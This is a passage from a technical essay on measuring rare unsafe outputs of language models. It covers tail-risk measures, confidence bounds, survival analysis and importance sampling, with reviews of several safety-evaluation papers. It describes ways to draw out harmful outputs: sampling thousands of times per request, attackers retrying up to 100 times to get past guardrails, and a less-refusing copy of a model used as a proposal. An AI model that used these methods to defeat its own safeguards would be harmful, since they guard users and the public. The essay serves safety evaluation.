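A common shortcut is to define CVaR as the average of all losses at or above VaR. Acerbi and Tasche warn that this can average over too many cases when losses take only a few values. Yes-or-no harm is an extreme example. When VaR is 0, every output has a loss at or above it, so the shortcut averages over all outputs and returns p, the overall probability of harm.

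CVaR becomes useful when harm is graded. Suppose one model is slightly rude in every output, with a harm score of 0.01, while another has a score of 1 on 1% of its outputs and 0 on the rest. Both have a mean of 0.01. At level 0.95, CVaR is 0.01 for the rude model and 0.2 for the dangerous one. VaR wrongly ranks the rude model as riskier, at 0.01 compared with 0 for the dangerous one.

The choice of level affects what CVaR measures even when scores are graded. In the graded version of the small example, only 0.25% of outputs are harmful to any degree. At level 0.95, the worst 5% includes all of them, so CVaR is again just the mean divided by 0.05. At level 0.998, CVaR averages only the worst 0.2%, all of which score 1, so it equals 1.

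*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) favours training against CVaR over limiting average harm, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones in an average. But with a yes-or-no judge and rare harm, CVaR equals the mean multiplied by a constant, so minimising it also minimises the mean. Any advantage has to come from a graded score or from differences between contexts.

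We can capture differences between contexts by treating p(U|c) as the loss. At level 0.95, CVaR over contexts is then 0.0001 for Model A and 0.002 for Model B. For this to work, the tester must estimate p(U|c) separately for each context, which takes many outputs per context. If the tester draws one output from each context and pools the 0-or-1 results, CVaR is 0.002 for both models.

### Does the tail change the ranking?

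*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compares means with conditional value at risk (CVaR) for eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models scored each response for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability, and *SHARP* combines the scores into one measure of harm with no upper limit. According to the abstract, models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their tails.

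The paper's results table gives a less dramatic picture. Ranking by CVaR at level 0.95 instead of the mean swaps Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other nine models keep their places. Those two have nearly equal means, 0.463 and 0.449, and their CVaRs are 3.50 and 3.78, a difference of 8%. The means also differ more in relative terms, with the highest almost fourteen times the lowest, compared with five times for CVaR. The worst 5% of 901 prompts is only about 45 responses, and according to the paper, some neighbouring models are statistically indistinguishable.

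So in this test the mean would have been nearly as good a guide. Tails still matter, since a model like B could exist, but a developer can't assume that CVaR will add much information beyond the mean.

### Prompt Risk Control

A developer who has chosen a risk measure can still only estimate it from a sample of contexts. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill et al., 2024) gives a way to choose a system prompt with a statistical guarantee. The developer writes several candidate prompts, runs each on the same set of example queries, and scores every output for a loss such as toxicity. The method then computes an upper bound on the chosen risk measure for each candidate and returns those whose bound is below a limit. The developer picks the most helpful of these. With probability at least 1 − δ, say 95%, the true risk of every returned prompt is within the limit.

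The simplest bound on a mean is Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to losses between 0 and 1. It adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed average, where *n* is the number of examples and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 500 examples and 95% confidence, this margin is about 0.055, which is far too large to show that a risk is as low as one in 10,000. Zollo and colleagues also use a tighter version, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound.

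For quantiles, the method sorts the observed losses and constructs a curve that, with high probability, lies above the true quantiles at every level at once. The height of the curve at one level bounds VaR, and its average from α to 1 bounds CVaR. A similar method bounds the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes. It is 0 when everyone bears the same loss and close to 1 when a few people bear nearly all of it. (For the unsafe probabilities of Models A and B, it would be 0 and 0.999.)

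In their main chatbot experiment, Zollo and colleagues tested 20 system prompts on 3,500 queries with Flan-T5-XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters. They wanted 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of outputs had a toxicity score of at most 0.05. The prompt with the best helpfulness score failed this test. Its output at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity suggested a bomb in answer to a question about sabotaging a roller coaster. The method selected an almost identical prompt that put more emphasis on positivity and kindness, and with that prompt the model refused the same request.

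This is a requirement on VaR and has VaR's main weakness, since 75,000 outputs in a million could be arbitrarily toxic without violating it. The score also came from Detoxify, a program that rates how toxic a text is, so polite instructions for something dangerous might score low.

The other experiments bounded different measures:

- **Mean:** For programming tasks, the authors bounded how often ten attempts by CodeLlama-7b would all fail. They ran 100 trials with 500 examples each, and the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound was close to the failure rate on fresh tasks.
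- **Median:** They bounded median toxicity on deliberately harmful queries, using scores from ordinary ones. A bound that ignored the difference was 0.00078, below the true figure of 0.00083. Their correction for the changed mix of queries gave 0.015, which is valid but about 19 times too high.
- **Gini coefficient:** For summaries of patients' medical questions, limiting inequality meant accepting a lower average quality.

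A median is a strange choice for harmful queries, because almost half the outputs could be disastrous without affecting it. The method can bound CVaR, but none of these experiments did so. Zollo and colleagues say that the guarantees apply to a population, not to each individual in it. They also say that the examples must come from the same distribution as real use or, with the correction, that the method needs unlabelled queries from real use. Sometimes no candidate meets the limit, and the method returns nothing.

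### What has followed

Two later methods control CVaR by adjusting a filter instead of the prompt. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has the model write several responses to each query and discards those that a program scores as too toxic. The method uses a sample of human ratings to set the cut-off so that the CVaR of human-rated toxicity stays below a target, even if the program often disagrees with people. If no response passes the filter, the model declines to answer. The proof assumes a large sample and a fixed population of queries.

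Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop the assumption of a fixed population. They adjust the cut-off after every round, making it stricter after very toxic outputs and looser after harmless ones. In tests with Llama 3.2 3B, the measured CVaR at level 0.85 stayed close to the target of 0.1, even when they made toxic responses more common over time. A fixed cut-off was safe but rejected far more responses than necessary.

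The guarantee covers the long-run record, so it gives little information about the next output. It also tightens slowly. At level 0.85, the main error term in the proof is still about 0.14 after 10,000 rounds, which is larger than the target. The evidence for close control therefore comes from the experiments, which used a scoring program instead of human raters.

The closest successor to Prompt Risk Control is a method for guardrails, which are filters that block malicious inputs or outputs. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use a general-purpose language model as the filter and search for a system prompt that misses few attacks while letting through as much harmless text as possible. When they chose from a fixed pool of 20 prompts, they could not certify any in four of twelve settings. A second procedure, CRISP, rewrites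 prompts in response to their measured risk, and it produced a certifiable prompt in all twelve. The miss rate on fresh test data never exceeded the target.

The targets were 10%, 20% and 30% of attacks, far above one in a million. Strict filtering also blocked many harmless texts. With GPT-4o mini as the filter and a 10% target, the CRISP prompt missed 2% of attacks on one dataset but blocked 42% of harmless texts.

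Jawad and colleagues certify a mean over attacks, so their certificate has the same weakness as the mean in the comparison of Models A and B. They tested this weakness by allowing an attacker up to 100 tries per attack and counting the attack as missed if any try got through. One ordinary prompt optimiser produced a filter that missed 80% of attacks by the fortieth try. The CRISP prompt with a 10% target still missed no more than 7% after 100 tries. This is encouraging, but the certificate doesn't cover it, as Jawad and colleagues say.

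Strict limits are often impossible to certify because the model makes too many mistakes. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tried three kinds of bound on 716 configurations and certified between 7% and 11% of them at strict targets. On one question-answering task, where the average risk was 80%, no configuration was certified even at a target of 20%.

### What averages hide and worst cases exaggerate

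An average depends heavily on which contexts it includes. If a model is unsafe in 1% of its answers to harmful requests, and such requests make up 1% of its traffic, the mean over all traffic is 0.0001. The mean over a benchmark of harmful requests is a hundred times higher. Both figures are correct, but a company could make its model look safer by adding harmless questions to the test.

An average of yes-or-no labels also leaves out severity. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines risk as a combination of how likely a hazardous outcome is and how serious its consequences are. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose multiplying severity by the chance that the user could carry out the harm. They assume this chance is lower when the plan needs more money, skill or equipment.

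The supremum doesn't require choosing a context distribution, but it includes contexts that nobody will ever send. If repeating dangerous text from the context counts as unsafe, the supremum is probably close to 1 for nearly every useful model, so it can't be used to choose between them. Testing can't establish it either, since the worst context may be one that no tester has tried.

Worst-context risk is more practical if the tester reports how many contexts the test covers. A test of 100 random contexts has a 9.5% chance of including one of Model B's bad contexts, while a test of 10,000 is almost certain to include one. The measured risk therefore tends to rise with the size of the test, even though the model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues use this growth to forecast the risk in deployments much larger than their tests. Behaviour frequency doesn't grow with test size, and some methods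 can certify that at most a small share of contexts exceeds a given τ.

The mean is the right number for estimating how many unsafe outputs ordinary use will produce, because multiplying it by the number of uses gives the expected count, even if some contexts recur. Aggregate risk is the better choice if a single unsafe output would be a disaster. Neither is enough for deliberate misuse, so a developer should also report an upper quantile, such as the 99.99th percentile, over the kinds of contexts that attackers try. CVaR is worth adding when the harm scores are graded and the differences between them are meaningful. If there is room to report only two numbers, the mean and a high quantile over contexts would be enough to tell Model A from Model B.

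## How many samples does it take to see a rare unsafe output?

Most measures of risk, including the mean and the upper quantiles, depend on p(U|c). The simplest way to estimate it is plain sampling, which draws *n* outputs in one context and takes the share that are unsafe. This works for any model that a tester can query, and the estimate is right on average, but a small p(U|c) takes many outputs to estimate well.

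Write *p* for p(U|c). Each label is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging *n* independent labels divides the variance by *n*. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is the square root of the result:

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A standard error of 0.0001 is excellent if *p* is 0.1 and useless if *p* is one in a million, so we divide by *p* to get the relative standard error:

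√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np), when *p* is small.

The accuracy depends on *np*, the expected number of unsafe outputs in the sample. A relative standard error of 10% requires *np* to be about 100. If *p* is 10⁻⁶, that means drawing 100/10⁻⁶ = 10⁸ outputs, and the estimate would still be off by more than 10% about a third of the time.

If each output is 500 tokens, 10⁸ outputs come to 50 billion tokens. At one dollar per million tokens, the tester would pay $50,000 for a single context, plus the cost of the judge. For the same accuracy, the small example would need about 40,000 outputs at temperature 1, where *p* was 0.002495, and about 15 million at temperature 0.5.

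Finding one unsafe output takes far fewer samples than measuring how common they are. If each output is independently unsafe with probability *p*, the chance of finding at least one in *n* outputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*.

| p(U\|c) | Outputs for a 95% chance of at least one unsafe output | Outputs for a relative standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 10,000 |
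| 0.001 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 100 million |

Importance sampling can lower these numbers by drawing from a model that produces unsafe output more often and correcting for the difference.

### When every output is safe

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 outputs and all of them are safe. The estimate of *p* is zero, but *p* itself may not be. If *p* were 0.001, the chance of 10,000 safe outputs in a row would be about 1 in 22,000, so we can rule that value out. If *p* were 0.0001, the chance would be 37%, so we can't rule that out.

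The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a run of *n* safe outputs would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if all *n* sampled outputs are safe, the 95% upper confidence limit on *p*, the probability of an unsafe output, is about 3/*n*. For 10,000 safe outputs, the limit is 0.0003. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%, so raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra samples than lowering the limit to very small values. Showing with 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a million takes about three million outputs, all of them safe. If one of them is unsafe, the limit rises to about 1.6 in a million.

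A model whose risk is below the limit can easily fail such a test. If *p* is one in two million, the model has a 78% chance of producing at least one unsafe output in three million. To pass 95% of the time, a model would need a *p* almost sixty times lower than the limit.

The limit 3/n is also a poor estimate of the true risk. Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that assigning frequencies to side effects this way can make them look more common than they are. A chatbot that gives 100 safe outputs has an upper limit of 3%, even if its true risk is one in a billion.

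The limit applies to p(U|c) if all 10,000 outputs came from one context c, and to the mean of p(U|c) over the context distribution if each output came from a freshly drawn context. In the second case, the model could still give an unsafe output every time in 1 out of 10,000 contexts, because the test would have a 37% chance of missing all such contexts.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

When some sampled outputs are unsafe, the tester needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. A common shortcut is to take the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, but this works badly for rare events. If no sampled output is unsafe, the estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only 0.

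The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, avoids this problem by using the exact probabilities of each possible count. If *k* of *n* outputs are unsafe, the ends of the 95% interval, p_L and p_U, satisfy

P(*k* or more unsafe outputs, if p = p_L) = 0.025,

P(*k* or fewer unsafe outputs, if p = p_U) = 0.025.

Any value below the interval would make the observed count surprisingly high, and any value above it would make the count surprisingly low. Software computes the two ends as quantiles of the beta distribution. The lower end is the 2.5% quantile with parameters *k* and *n* − *k* + 1, or 0 if *k* is zero. The upper end is the 97.5% quantile with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*.

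| Unsafe outputs in 10,000 | Estimate of *p* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.84 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 | 10⁻² | 8.1 × 10⁻³ to 1.2 × 10⁻² |

With no unsafe outputs, the upper end is 3.7/n instead of 3/n because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A tester who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% there, which gives the rule of three again. With one unsafe output, the upper end is 220 times the lower end. With ten, it is still almost four times the lower end. (Angell and colleagues give the interval for ten in a footnote, but a misprint makes the upper end 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the lower end.)

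At least 95% of tests like this will produce an interval that contains the true value of *p*, whatever that value is. This holds only if the outputs are independent and the tester chooses *n* in advance. Someone who keeps checking the interval and stops when it looks good loses the guarantee.

The same interval works for whole conversations. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) defined four probability distributions over five-question conversations for each of 68 harmful goals involving cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons. They drew 50 conversations from each distribution and counted a conversation as a failure if GPT-4o judged any of the model's answers catastrophic. The answers within a conversation depend on each other, but the interval only requires the 50 conversations to be independent.

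DeepSeek-R1 had the highest result, with a typical interval of 0.721 to 0.935 on cybercrime. For Amazon's Nova Premier, the typical interval on cybercrime was 0 to 0.071 under two of the four distributions, which is the interval for no failures in 50 conversations. Fifty conversations are enough to show that a model fails often, but not that it fails rarely, because the upper limit is 7.1% even if the model never fails. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations without a failure.

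The typical intervals that Wang and colleagues report combine the median lower end and the median upper end across many goals, so they aren't 95% confidence intervals for any one quantity. They chose 50 conversations because the intervals seemed to stabilise at about that number, but intervals keep narrowing roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of conversations. In one of their tests of Llama 3.3 70B, the interval was 0.462 to 0.745, and four times as many conversations would have roughly halved its width.

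### What one output per request misses

Many safety tests check only one greedy output per request. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2025; first posted in 2024) examines what such tests miss. It deals mainly with unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it no longer reveals certain information, such as private data or copyrighted text.

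One of their test models was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They asked it questions about the books, such as who Harry's best friends are, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. The model seemed to have forgotten when they used greedy decoding, but it gave some correct answers when they sampled. For 38% of the questions, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability of a leak was above 10%.

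An upper limit above 10% means only that the test couldn't rule out a leak rate that high on those questions. Even twenty answers with no leaks would give an upper limit of 14%. The stronger evidence is that sampling produced correct answers from a model that seemed to have forgotten them.

In another test, a small model had to forget facts about invented authors, and its answers were scored by their similarity to the correct ones. For all four existing unlearning methods, the average score over sampled answers was slightly or clearly below the greedy score. For example, one method scored 0.33 with greedy decoding and averaged 0.32 over samples. Greedy decoding therefore did not understate the average leak in this test, but it hid the spread, because methods with the same greedy score on a question could differ in how often they gave revealing answers.

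Scholten and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to a harmful request from each of three small models. For every model, the average toxicity of these answers was well above that of the greedy answer.

They also give a bound for graded scores. If h is the score of the next output, then with probability at least 1 − α,

P(h > x) ≤ (share of sampled outputs scoring above x) + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)),

for every threshold *x* at once. This comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of scores can be from the true one. It lets the tester choose *x* after seeing the results, but at a high price. With 1,024 outputs and 95% confidence, the added margin is 0.038, so the bound is 3.8% even if no output scores above *x*. If the tester chooses *x* in advance, the rule of three gives 0.29%. Reducing the margin to 0.0001 would take about 150 million outputs,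 compared with 30,000 for the rule of three. For rare harm, it is much better to fix the cut-off first.

The 313-request experiment by Angell and colleagues was much larger, with more than 15 million outputs across the five models. The requests came from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and an output counted as harmful if its judge score was at least 0.75. The table gives the results for each model.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
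|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The percentages in the last column can be high even when the risk per output is tiny. If every request had the same probability of an unsafe output, a value of about 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ would produce the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The judge may also have mislabeled some safe outputs as harmful, and such errors matter more when real harm is rare.

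The number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful outputs for fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples it gave them for more.

Suppose one model gives a harmful answer half the time to 2 requests in 100 and never to the others. A second model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand times to 50 of the 100 requests and never to the rest. With one sample per request, the first model will answer 1% of requests harmfully on average and the second only 0.05%. With 10,000 samples per request, the figures are about 2% and 50%. The second model is twenty times safer for people who ask once, but less safe against someone willing to ask thousands of times. When the number of samples per request, n, is large, the test approximately measures behaviour frequency, the share of requests whose probability of a harmful answer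 exceeds a threshold, here about 1/n.

Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful output for about 82% of the requests. For each of these requests, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on p(U|c) of 0.0003, which still allows 300 harmful outputs per million uses. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so some of them may be. To make the limits for all 313 requests hold at once with 95% confidence, a tester can divide the 5% among the requests, which raises the limit for a request with no harmful outputs to about 0.0009.

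### How long until the first unsafe output?

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) defines the time-to-unsafe-sampling, *T*, as the number of outputs a model generates for the same prompt, up to and including the first unsafe one. If the first 41 are safe and the 42nd is unsafe, *T* is 42.

When the outputs are independent and *p* stays the same, *T* has a geometric distribution:

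P(T = t) = (1 − p)^(t−1) × p.

The first t − 1 outputs have to be safe and the next one unsafe. The mean of *T* is 1/p. The number of outputs by which the chance of an unsafe one reaches τ is

ln(1 − τ)/ln(1 − p), rounded up.

In the small example at temperature 1, it takes 401 outputs on average to see an unsafe one, but there is a 50% chance of seeing one within the first 278 and a 10% chance within the first 43. If outputs are independent, we can work out *p* from any one of these numbers, at least approximately, so the distribution of *T* contains the same information as *p*.

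A single observed value of *T* gives a poor estimate of *p*, though. The obvious estimate, 1/T, is too high on average because *T* is sometimes very small by chance. When *p* is 0.0001, the average of 1/T is about nine times *p*.

We can count *T*, the number of attempts up to the first success, even when there is no single *p*. For example, the chance of success may change each time an attacker rewords a refused request.

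Often the tester never observes *T*. If *p* is one in a million and the tester stops after 500 outputs, all 500 will almost certainly be safe, and the tester learns only that *T* is more than 500. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a medical trial. Recording *T* as 500 would exaggerate the risk. So would dropping the context from the data, because only contexts where an unsafe output appeared early would remain. Estimating *p* as zero would understate it. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with censored times.

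Davidov and colleagues use it to predict a lower bound on *T* for a new context without drawing any outputs there. They aim for bounds that hold in 90% of cases, meaning that *T* is at least as large as the bound. The method has four steps:

1. Draw many outputs in each of a set of training contexts, and train a program to predict *p* from the text of the context. The geometric formula turns each prediction into quantiles of *T*.
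2. Choose at random which contexts to test in a second set. In each chosen context, draw outputs until one is unsafe or the number reaches a limit based on the predicted quantiles. Draw none in the others.
3. Estimate how often an unsafe output arrives before the predicted quantile. A context that had a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times, to make up for similar contexts that the test skipped.
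4. Find the highest quantile level at which this happens at most 10% of the time, and use that level to set the bound in new contexts.

Testing a context only part of the way would waste outputs, because safe outputs that stop short of the bound can't show whether it holds. Contexts with low predicted risk need long runs, so the method selects them less often. A context that needs four times as many outputs as another is generally half as likely to be selected. The tester must set the limits before drawing outputs, because extending the test wherever the results look suspicious would bias the estimate.

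The guarantee doesn't require the predictions to be accurate, although bad predictions make the bounds less useful. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to set the bound, the share of new cases in which the bound holds is at least

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ)/m).

Here 1 − α is the target, *m* is the number of contexts in the second set, and γ is the largest weight any context can have in step 3.

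The main experiment used about 99,000 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection for testing whether models produce toxic text. Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million completions, and a completion counted as unsafe if Detoxify scored it at 0.5 or higher. The second set had about 20,000 contexts, and γ was 2. For δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees that the bounds hold in at least 85.6% of cases, a little below the 90% target.

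In practice, the bounds held in close to 90% of cases at every sampling budget, from an average of 10 outputs per context in the second set to 1,200. The uncorrected predictions gave bounds that were lower than necessary. A simpler method of allocating samples gave bounds that failed too often when the budget was small. In a separate simulation with known probabilities, the bounds came close to the best possible as the budget grew.

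However, the method can't distinguish between extremely low risks. The settings capped each bound at twice the average budget, so the largest budget could give a bound of at most 2,400 outputs. For independent outputs, a 90% bound of 2,400 corresponds to a *p* of about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. Contexts with risks of one in a million and one in a billion could both reach the cap and look equally safe.

The 90% is also an average over contexts, so bounds that always held in 90% of contexts and always failed in the rest would meet the target. Davidov and colleagues suggest using the bounds to set usage limits and to flag risky requests for stronger checks, but they warn that the guarantee doesn't apply to contexts selected for having especially high or low bounds. If a company allowed unlimited retries wherever the bound was high, for example, the bound could fail in more than 10% of those contexts. The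 guarantee also assumes that new contexts come from the same distribution as the test contexts.

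## Can rare unsafe outputs be made common and then reweighted?

Plain sampling is slow when *p* is small because nearly every output is safe. Importance sampling instead draws outputs from a proposal model that produces unsafe ones more often. Each unsafe output is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal model.

### The weight

Let q(y|c) be the probability that the proposal gives to output *y*. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum for p(U|c) by q(y|c) leaves the sum unchanged:

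p(U|c) = Σ p(y|c) × h(y,c) = Σ q(y|c) × [p(y|c)/q(y|c)] × h(y,c).

The right-hand side is an average over the proposal's outputs. The tester therefore draws *n* outputs from the proposal, gives each unsafe one the weight w = p(y|c)/q(y|c) and each safe one a zero, and takes the mean of all *n* values. If the proposal produces a particular unsafe output a hundred times as often as the original model does, that output has a weight of 0.01.

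In the small example, the model began with "answer" with probability 0.01. Suppose the proposal begins with "answer" half the time and otherwise behaves like the original. Unsafe direct answers are then 10% of its outputs, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Refusals that turn unsafe are 0.025% of its outputs, each with a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If safe outputs count as zero, the average weight is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.00025 × 1.98 = 0.002495, which is the original risk.

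The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test is p(U|c), as long as the proposal can produce every unsafe output the original can (the support condition). If q(y|c) is zero for some of these outputs, they never appear in the sample and the estimate is too low on average. Plain softmax sampling meets the condition, but top-p truncation of the proposal could break it.

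The best possible proposal is

q*(y|c) = p(y|c) × h(y,c)/p(U|c).

It produces only unsafe outputs, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight then equals p(U|c), so a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because the formula contains the unknown risk, but it shows what to aim for. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error into two parts that measure how far a proposal falls short:

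[(1 − r)/r + D/r]/n.

Here *r* is the share of the proposal's outputs that are unsafe. *D* is the variance of the weights among unsafe outputs, divided by the square of their mean. *D* is zero when the proposal produces unsafe outputs in the same relative proportions as the original model.

### What 500 draws can do

Suppose *p* is 10⁻⁴ and the tester can draw at most 500 outputs. Plain sampling then has a relative standard error of about 450%. In 95% of tests, no unsafe output appears and the estimate is zero. In the rest, the estimate is at least 0.002, twenty times the true value.

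Suppose unsafe outputs have a probability of 10⁻⁴ under the model and 20% under the proposal, and all have equal weights. Each weight is then 10⁻⁴/0.2 = 0.0005. With 500 outputs from the proposal, the relative standard error is √(0.8/(0.2 × 500)), or about 9%. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million outputs for the same accuracy.

Reweighting can fail when the weights are unequal. Suppose U has two halves, each with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵ under the original model. The proposal produces the first half 20% of the time, but gives the second half a total probability of only 10⁻⁷. In 500 draws, the chance of seeing any output from the second half is about 1 in 20,000. The tester will almost certainly find about 100 unsafe outputs, all from the first half, and estimate the risk at 5 × 10⁻⁵, half its true value. The observed weights will look regular, so the tester will calculate a relative error of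 only about 9%.

If an output from the second half is drawn, its weight is 5 × 10⁻⁵/10⁻⁷ = 500. Averaged over 500 draws, this weight adds 1 to the estimate, which is then slightly above 1 and impossible as a probability. The estimate is still unbiased, because the rare, very high results exactly balance the common low ones. However, its true relative error is about 7,000%, far worse than with plain sampling.

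The proposal for the small example has a milder form of this problem. In 88% of tests with 500 draws, no refusal turns unsafe, and the estimate is about 0.002 instead of 0.002495. When one refusal does turn unsafe, the estimate rises to about 0.006. Real proposals could easily fail this way, because a model altered to refuse less often will also produce fewer refusals that turn unsafe halfway through.

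An importance sampling estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so it can be ten or more times the true risk in at most 10% of tests. There is no similar limit on how often it can be ten times too low. The estimate is therefore better evidence for a lower bound on the risk than for an upper bound.

### Can the weights show that something is wrong?

Long outputs make unequal weights hard to avoid, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the original model gives each of 500 tokens a probability just 2% higher than the proposal does, the weight is about 20,000. Statisticians call it weight degeneracy when a few huge weights dominate the total.

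The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)²/Σ w²,

which equals the number of weights if they are all the same and falls to 1 if a single weight dominates. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) explains why people rely on it: estimating the variance of the estimate is usually harder than the original problem. It is a rough guide at best. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that its derivation needs so many assumptions that it is hard to consider the formula even a reasonable approximation.

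A low ESS is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high ESS is only weak evidence that the estimate is right. In the example with two halves, the ESS of the unsafe outputs is typically about 100, the best possible value, even though half the risk is missing. It drops to about 1 only if the sample includes an output from the missing half. Yang and colleagues also argue that observed weights can't show that a proposal covers the unsafe outputs nobody has seen.

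Other checks miss the same problem. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a curve to the largest weights and summarises how heavy their tail is with a number, k̂. It treats the estimate and its error bars as unreliable when k̂ is above 0.7. In our example, k̂ would be below that threshold. Another check is whether the average weight over all outputs, safe and unsafe, is close to 1, but the missing half would lower that average by only 0.00005.

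Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in a fairly general setting the number of draws needed is about *e* raised to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the proposal. This divergence is the average, over the target, of the log of the ratio of target probability to proposal probability. For a rare event, the target is the original model's distribution restricted to U, as *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) notes. Plain sampling at *p* = 10⁻⁴ therefore needs about 10,000 draws, and the proposal with equal weights needs about five.

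For the proposal that rarely samples half of U, the formula gives about 3,500 draws, but finding that half would take around ten million. The formula works when the logs of the weights cluster around their average. Here they don't, because half the risk comes from outputs with a weight of 0.00025 and the other half from outputs with a weight of 500.

### A less safe copy as the proposal

Angell and colleagues, whose 10,000-sample experiment showed how often harmful outputs eventually appear, wanted to estimate each request's risk with less computation. They propose using a modified copy of the model under test that refuses less often. The stronger the modification, the more unsafe outputs the copy gives, but the less it resembles the original. They therefore bring the copy closer to the original in two ways.

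The first is mixing, in which the software draws each token from the original model with probability α and from the modified copy otherwise. This keeps the ratio for each token to at most 1/α, but it doesn't usefully cap the weight of the whole output. With α = 0.5, each ratio is at most 2, but the product over 500 tokens could reach 2⁵⁰⁰. Choosing between the two models once per output would cap the whole weight at 1/α. In the example with two halves, an α of 0.1 would lower the largest weight from 500 to at most 10, but 500 draws would still almost always miss the second half.

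The second is switching, in which the modified copy writes the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. After the switch, every ratio is exactly 1, so only the first few tokens affect the weight. This works well for harmful requests if the opening words usually determine whether the model refuses.

The tester still has to choose the strength of the modification, the mixing share and the switching point. Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which looks for the settings that bring the proposal closest to the ideal q*. It works in three steps:

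1. Draw outputs using many randomly chosen settings, and keep the unsafe ones.
2. Weight each unsafe output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the random mixture that produced it.
3. For every candidate setting, calculate the weighted average of log q(y|c) over these outputs, and pick the setting with the highest value.

The third step only scores existing outputs, so it needs no new ones. It favours proposals that are likely to produce the unsafe outputs that the original model would also be likely to produce. But if no setting produced a certain kind of unsafe output in the first step, that kind has no influence on the choice. Angell and colleagues chose one proposal using 10% of their requests, then used it for all the requests.

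### How accurate were the estimates?

They tested the method on the same five models and 313 harmful requests as before, with 1,000 draws per request. The estimates generally agreed with the share of harmful outputs among 10,000 plain samples. For every model, the chosen settings gave a lower error than the other modification strengths they tried. They conclude that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 draws can estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴.

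A second test used harmless questions that invite a bad answer, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. Twenty questions were meant to provoke made-up facts and twenty to provoke sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. For both models, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

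The evidence is good for probabilities around 1% and weak near 10⁻⁴. A reference value of 10⁻⁴ comes from a single harmful output in 10,000 samples, so it is compatible with widely different estimates. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which plain sampling produced no harmful output, so the comparison covers few of the rarest risks. A request with a true risk of 10⁻⁵ has a 9.5% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference value will be at least ten times too high.

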